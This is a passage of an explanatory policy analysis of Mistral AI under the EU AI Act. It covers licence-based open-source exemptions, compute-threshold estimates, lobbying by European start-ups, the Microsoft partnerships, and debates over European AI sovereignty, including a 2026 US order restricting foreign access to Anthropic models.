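| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Depends on the modification | 13 trillion |
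| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Probably fails | 32 trillion |

Large 3 is the simplest case, because its Apache 2.0 licence grants all the required freedoms. The standard MIT licence would also qualify, so the status of Medium 3.5 depends on what Mistral changed in that licence. Mistral's modified MIT licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, withheld all rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. A clause like that would almost certainly disqualify a model, since it works like the user limits that the guidelines rule out. Mistral wrote its own licence for Large 4, its flagship. That licence very likely contains restrictions, since Mistral could have used Apache 2.0 again if it wanted to grant every freedom. Any limit on commercial use or on the size of the user would leave Large 4 subject to all four duties of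 Article 53, even though anyone can download it.

The last column concerns computation. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. The usual rule of thumb is:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

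A token is a word or part of a word. For each token during training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter used to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at 10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 billion), or about 41 trillion tokens. Large 4 uses 52 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The figures for Large 2 and Medium 3.5 assume that these models use all their parameters for every token.

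Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it used. The Chinese company Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and even with that many, Mistral 7B would be safely below the threshold. It may not even count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines, which use 10^23 FLOP as an indication. Reaching that level would have taken about 2.3 trillion tokens. The newer models could fall on either side of the threshold. If Mistral had trained both Medium 3.5 and Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens, Medium 3.5 would be above it, at about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the much larger Large 4 below it, at about 6 × 10^24.

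The rule of thumb probably understates the computation that counts under the Act, because Recital 111 includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, both of which modern developers do a lot.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, or as soon as it knows the model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. There is no public notification from Mistral, but this proves little because the notice goes only to the Commission. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, where outsiders could check for Mistral's models. Mistral signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, which suggests that it expected to have such a model sooner or later, but doesn't indicate which one.

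If Large 3 is under the threshold and Mistral has not monetised it in the legal sense, Mistral needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary for it. Above the threshold, the licence does not change Mistral's obligations. Even if Large 3 qualifies, the exemption saves Mistral little work, because it has to document its closed models anyway.

### Open-washing and the threshold

Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer presents a model as open but withholds much of what others would need to study or rebuild it. The Act leaves room for this, because a developer can qualify for the open-source exemptions without releasing its training data or training code. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, describes the Act's wording as a narrow interpretation of "open source".

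Members of the coalition had set a higher standard. EleutherAI published an 800-gigabyte training dataset, and later 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 intermediate versions of each, so that researchers could follow how a model changes as it learns. A reporter investigating why Lensa, a portrait app, produced sexualised pictures of women could search LAION's open dataset and find the training images responsible. Nobody can do that with the weights of Mistral 7B alone. The exemption is the same for both kinds of release, so it gives a company no reason to publish its data.

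Defenders of the exemption can answer that the Act still requires a summary of training data because weights reveal so little, and that the guidelines exclude the restrictive licences that companies most often pass off as open source. The first answer is weaker, because a newspaper could use a list of the main datasets to judge whether a developer probably used its archive, but the list would not have let the reporter trace Lensa's pictures to particular images.

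The other main criticism is that the threshold misses capable models trained with less computation. As training methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same computation each year, so a fixed threshold misses more of these models over time. Recital 111 describes computation as only an approximation. The Commission can amend the threshold, and it can place an individual model in the upper tier if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as the number of users and the tools the model can operate. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

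These powers address the criticism reasonably well for closed models, which the developer can change or withdraw after the Commission steps in. They are much less effective for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies downloaded before the Commission acted. Recital 110 lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk. Lowering the threshold for open models would be one response, but it would burden the research groups that the exemption is meant to protect.

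The European Parliament and the Council tightened one rule with open releases in mind. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban also applies to open-source systems, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited systems. When people get round the safeguards, however, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer released the system.

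### What developers on Hugging Face write about the Act

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) reports how often developers refer to the law on Hugging Face. The three University of Passau researchers collected every public model, dataset and demonstration app created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, where developers describe their work, for the Act's name, abbreviation or number. Two people then read the 2,000 matches and discarded the irrelevant ones, many of which matched because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language.

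They were left with 1,394 cards, or 0.033%. Of these, 1,012 described models, and nearly all of those briefly stated that the model complied with the Act or that someone else, often the user, was responsible for compliance. Few explained how. Nine of the 1,394 cards claimed the Act did not apply. One developer treated the 10^23 figure from the guidelines as a limit in the law itself.

The researchers warn against reading 0.033% as a compliance rate. The search could miss a developer that published its training summary and copyright policy without naming the Act, or on its own website, and could count one that wrote "EU AI Act compliant" on a card but had done nothing. The denominator is also unsuitable, because more than half of the cards belong to datasets and apps, which have no duties under Article 53, and many of the models are small, specialised or made by hobbyists. The search also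 missed cards in other languages and repositories that are not freely accessible.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers stay silent because they think, in many cases wrongly, that the open-source exemption covers them. Posting a model on Hugging Face is not enough without a suitable licence, and the researchers cite earlier work in which only 37.8% of models there declared one in machine-readable form. Their suspicion is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it. Measuring compliance would require identifying the models that are legally general-purpose and checking whether each has a copyright policy and a published training summary, which the Act requires even for openly licensed models.

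## Whether the campaign served European sovereignty

Mistral and its allies objected to the cost of regulating models and argued that Europe would lose control of a technology it was coming to depend on unless European companies could build their own. Cédric O made both points in 2023, writing that the planned rules on foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

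### The argument and its appeal to governments

According to the sovereignty argument, the owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model from a company or ministry that relies on it, and a foreign government can order the owner to do so. A user who holds the weights can examine the model, adapt it and keep running it whatever anyone abroad decides. Supporters of the campaign added that Europe could count on such models only if European firms made them, and that heavy legal duties would crush new firms while Google and Microsoft could absorb the cost.

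Only the last step of the argument concerns the AI Act, and it is the weakest. The duties would also have bound American companies selling in Europe, and the law could have spared small developers through a tiered approach, which France, Germany and Italy opposed in their non-paper. Someone could accept the other steps and still want developers to test their models before release.

The sovereignty argument appealed to the French state because France wanted its own AI industry. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in November 2023 that France had pinned its hopes for a "European ChatGPT" on Mistral. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, similarly told diplomats and industry representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment*, a 2024 analysis of European industrial policy, traces similar calls for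 high-tech investment back to the 1970s and 1980s, when Europeans feared falling behind Japan and the United States. Politics also played a part. An internal memo at Habeck's ministry in April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the press was covering the subject so widely.

### Access to ministers

Lobbying watchdogs in Brussels, France and Germany accused Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that also trained language models, of using privileged access to national governments to weaken the Act. They said American technology companies benefited most.

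Corporate Europe Observatory summarised the evidence in March 2024. Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department, little more than two months after the company was founded. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat where he met the whole government. LobbyControl, the German watchdog, obtained papers in which the company asked the government to regulate applications but not models, which became the German position.

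The watchdogs paid particular attention to O. As a minister in 2022, he told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation", and accepted that Europe's rules might differ from America's as a result. A year later he helped organise the company letter against Parliament's draft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, when he left office the HATVP, France's conflict-of-interest authority, barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also noted that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. He and Mensch both sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

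If Corporate Europe Observatory described the ban correctly, O's shareholding needs an explanation. The authority might have limited the ban to certain companies or a certain period, or approved the Mistral shares separately. Corporate Europe Observatory did not say, and it printed no reply from O or Mistral. Their public arguments in 2023 were about the law itself, so they don't rebut a complaint about conflicts of interest, but O's financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong.

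The meetings, O's change of position and his stake in the company are reasonably well documented. The claim that this access changed government policy is an inference, though a plausible one for France given Polu's remark. But Polu ran a different company and did not say which announcement he meant. Both governments also had their own reasons to want a national champion, and they had heard the same argument from others. Minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that in March 2023, a month before Mistral was founded, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

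American companies had their own access to senior Commission officials. Of the 97 meetings on AI that those officials held in 2023, up to the group's November investigation, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten of the meetings. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were European companies that Paris and Berlin could protect, which probably made it much easier for the two governments to adopt a familiar argument.

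### The Microsoft deal of February 2024

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states approved the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership under which Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft became the first outside cloud provider to offer Mistral Large. It also invested €15 million in Mistral, a small sum compared with what the company had already raised.

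The timing of Mistral's partnership with Microsoft angered people who had taken the sovereignty argument seriously. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral had been negotiating the deal while lobbying to soften the law. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote that many people involved in the Act had noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was in effect doing their "dirty work".

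Green members of the European Parliament asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission announced that it would look at the partnership under competition law. Competition officials examine whether a deal harms a market, so their review would not cover whether Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

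The overlap is a fact, but the claim that Mistral acted for Microsoft is much harder to support. Mistral had its own interest in lighter rules, and the two companies took different positions. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft told member states that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Mensch and the three governments wanted no binding rules on any foundation model. If Mistral had been acting for Microsoft, it would presumably have asked for the same rules as Microsoft, although Microsoft would have gained from either outcome.

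The better complaint is that Mistral may not have told ministers it was negotiating with an American firm while they were defending it as Europe's alternative to such firms. If it did not tell them, it left out something relevant to their decision, whatever its motives.

### What held European developers back

The later history of the two start-ups partly tests O's prediction. Aleph Alpha announced in September 2024 that it was moving away from training its own models, almost a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply. Andrulis had called the final text "fine". The AI Now Institute links such retreats to the rising cost of training and to capable free models such as Meta's Llama, which make it hard for companies to charge for their own.

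Mistral grew quickly under the law that Mensch had opposed in principle. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which calls the round the largest ever equity raise by a European technology company. The law's binding duties and two tiers did not prevent a European developer from attracting money. This doesn't completely refute O, because he was attacking a stricter draft that never took effect, and fines for model developers had only just become possible.

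Mistral's own requests have also changed. In its policy playbook, the company asks for simpler digital rules, but most of the document concerns demand, computing power, capital and skilled staff. Mistral wants public buyers in strategic sectors to prefer European-controlled suppliers, and EU institutions to use European AI unless no viable alternative exists. Businesses that use certified European computing infrastructure would get a 20% tax credit. Training above a certain scale would have to use infrastructure established in the EU, particularly for the public sector.

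Several of these proposals would add regulation. One would require AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million to submit independently verified environmental assessments to win public contracts, and would make those assessments part of the technical documentation under Article 53. Another would charge all commercial model providers a levy on their revenue to fund new cultural content, and in return would protect them from liability for training on web material. Mistral now wants rules that create a market for European suppliers, which is a coherent sovereignty policy but very different from keeping models out of the law.

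### The American cut-off of June 2026

The best evidence for the sovereignty argument is a US Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models it had released days earlier. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

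The cut-off was temporary, but it mattered to European companies and governments, which had been trying to get access to Mythos. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and defenders needed to know about these before attackers did. In Nolan (2026), *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". A month earlier he had told the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state".

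He was right about the danger of a foreign government switching off a model, which was hypothetical in 2023 but had happened by mid-2026. The US government could not have done the same to a copy of Mixtral on a server in Lyon. That protection comes from holding the weights, not from the supplier's nationality alone. A customer who rents one of Mistral's closed models can also lose access, although the decision would fall under French and EU law.

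Mistral could not replace what Europe had lost, either. Nolan judged that Mistral's models were not competitive with the best from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or with some Chinese ones. That gap may not matter to a bank that needs a system to summarise documents, but it would matter a lot to a cybersecurity agency trying to find flaws before an attacker with a better model does.

### Weights, chips, cloud and capital

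Keeping an existing model running takes much less than building the next one. The table separates the things a European user of Mistral's open models depends on.

| Dependency | Who controls it | Effect of a foreign cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already downloaded | The user | The model keeps running |
| Future models | Mistral | None directly, if Mistral can still train them |
| Data centres | Mistral, other European operators or American clouds | Depends on the operator |
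| Advanced chips | Mainly Nvidia, an American company | Installed chips keep working, but expansion stalls |
| New capital | European, Asian and American investors | Growth slows |

Mistral has made the most progress on data centres. In July 2026 it agreed a multibillion-dollar deal under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, without taking a new stake in the company. In 2024, by contrast, Mistral was to train on Microsoft's servers. AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026) reports that Mistral is putting €4 billion into data centres, with one running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden. It aims for 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030, which is still small compared with what American firms are building.

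This improves Mistral's position, but a European infrastructure project now relies partly on an American customer. Mistral told AFP that the deal made its expansion easier to finance. The new capacity will run on thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Microsoft and Mistral (2026), and Mistral's models also reach many businesses through Microsoft's software. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the arrangement to Dastin in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* as a way to combine American and European technology with "continuous and assured access". Some customers will be able to run Mistral's open models on their own hardware with no outside connection. That would have protected them in June, but it would not secure the supply of new chips.

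Mistral's investors are similarly mixed. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, took about 11% of Mistral in 2025. The AI Now Institute considers those machines almost Europe's only leverage over AI hardware, which makes ASML an attractive shareholder for anyone who cares about sovereignty. But ASML doesn't make AI chips, so its stake gives Mistral no alternative to Nvidia. South Korea's Samsung led the €3 billion round of 2026. The other investors include Nvidia, the American funds Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, and funds managed by BlackRock, alongside the French state bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

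A minority investor normally can't switch off a model, so foreign money is a lesser worry than foreign chips. Public money raises a different problem, because the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The investment firm EQT manages the fund, which puts some distance between the Commission and the investment. But the Commission still enforces the AI Act against Mistral while backing a fund that profits if Mistral does well.

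How sovereign Mistral looks depends a good deal on the definition. In its playbook, the company counts a supplier as European if it has its seat and substantial operations in the EU and no outsider holds decisive control. Mistral could probably pass that test with Samsung, Nvidia and Microsoft among its shareholders, and the test doesn't cover where a supplier's chips come from. In its funding announcement, Mistral describes sovereignty as a customer's control over its data, models, computing and finished systems. A customer outside Europe could have that control as easily as a European one, which suits a company that earns about 40% of its revenue outside Europe.

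### "Build or surrender"

By autumn 2026 the argument had moved from regulation to whether Europe should build the most advanced models at all. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, held that Europe could gain more from using such models than from making them. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, called a competitive European laboratory unrealistic. Prominent Europeans were now recommending what Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, had predicted in 2023: "European applications built on top of American foundation models".

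Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay, "Build or surrender". Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, quotes him calling the idea "a fundamental mistake". He wrote that Europe had already left the internet's platforms to others and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He repeated the older point that the owner of a closed model sets the terms. Five days later he warned that companies building on foreign models would be left with "leftovers". Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agreed, and pointed out that money software companies used to spend on engineers' salaries now goes to AI models; without European models, it goes to the United States.

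The trade argument is the weaker part of Mensch's case. Importing a service is not a loss if the buyer earns more from it than it costs, and the €260 billion figure is not an estimate of what Europe would pay for AI models, because it covers cloud services and software of every kind. The security argument is stronger after June, because a company that builds its product on a model it can't replace may suddenly lose the product.

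His opponents' best argument is that Europe may not be able to build a leading model. A commentary from the Brussels university VUB, written just after the cut-off, accepted that a single American order could cut Europe off from the best AI, but still concluded that a European model at the top level was "simply impossible", mainly because the best models help to improve themselves. If that is right, Europe could spend heavily and remain behind. Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should compete on useful adoption instead and does not need the most powerful models to do so. By contrast, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders, called for much more investment and was timed for the negotiations on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

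Lawfare published a compromise called "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but have not done so. Europe would keep the people, industry and computing power to produce a good-enough model in a crisis, partly from open weights, without always trying to match the leaders. This seems the most sensible proposal because it is aimed at the danger exposed in June. It would still cost a lot, since Europe would have to buy the chips in advance and skilled researchers need models to train to stay in practice. The proposal also doesn't specify how far behind a model can fall before it stops being good enough.

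Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and wants to raise more capital to do so, while Legora's business depends on buying other companies' models.

### Chinese open models

Chinese developers complicate Mistral's position because they also publish strong open-weight models. A European company can download one, modify it, run it in a European data centre and keep it even if relations with Beijing collapse. If openness by itself brings sovereignty, Europe can have a good deal of it without Mistral.

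Mensch anticipated this when he wrote that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," according to *Mistral-Chef* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick. Users can keep a model they already have, but they have no say over whether or when the developer will publish the next one, or under what licence. KIberblick adds that two recent downloadable Chinese models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, already come with licence conditions that their makers could change at the next version.

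The reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up part of the original case. In 2023 Mistral presented open weights as the way to escape dependence on a few suppliers. If open weights only protect users from losing the models they already have, Europe also needs a developer that keeps releasing new ones. European users have no more say over Mistral's releases than over a Chinese company's. For example, Mistral announced Large 4 before publishing its weights or a licence.

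A developer in Paris has advantages that one in Beijing lacks. EU authorities can investigate and fine it on their own territory, and no foreign government can order it to stop publishing. Location also matters for trust, because weights alone reveal so little about a model's training that a European buyer needs information from the developer and an authority able to demand it. This is an argument for the kind of binding duties that Mistral campaigned against in 2023.
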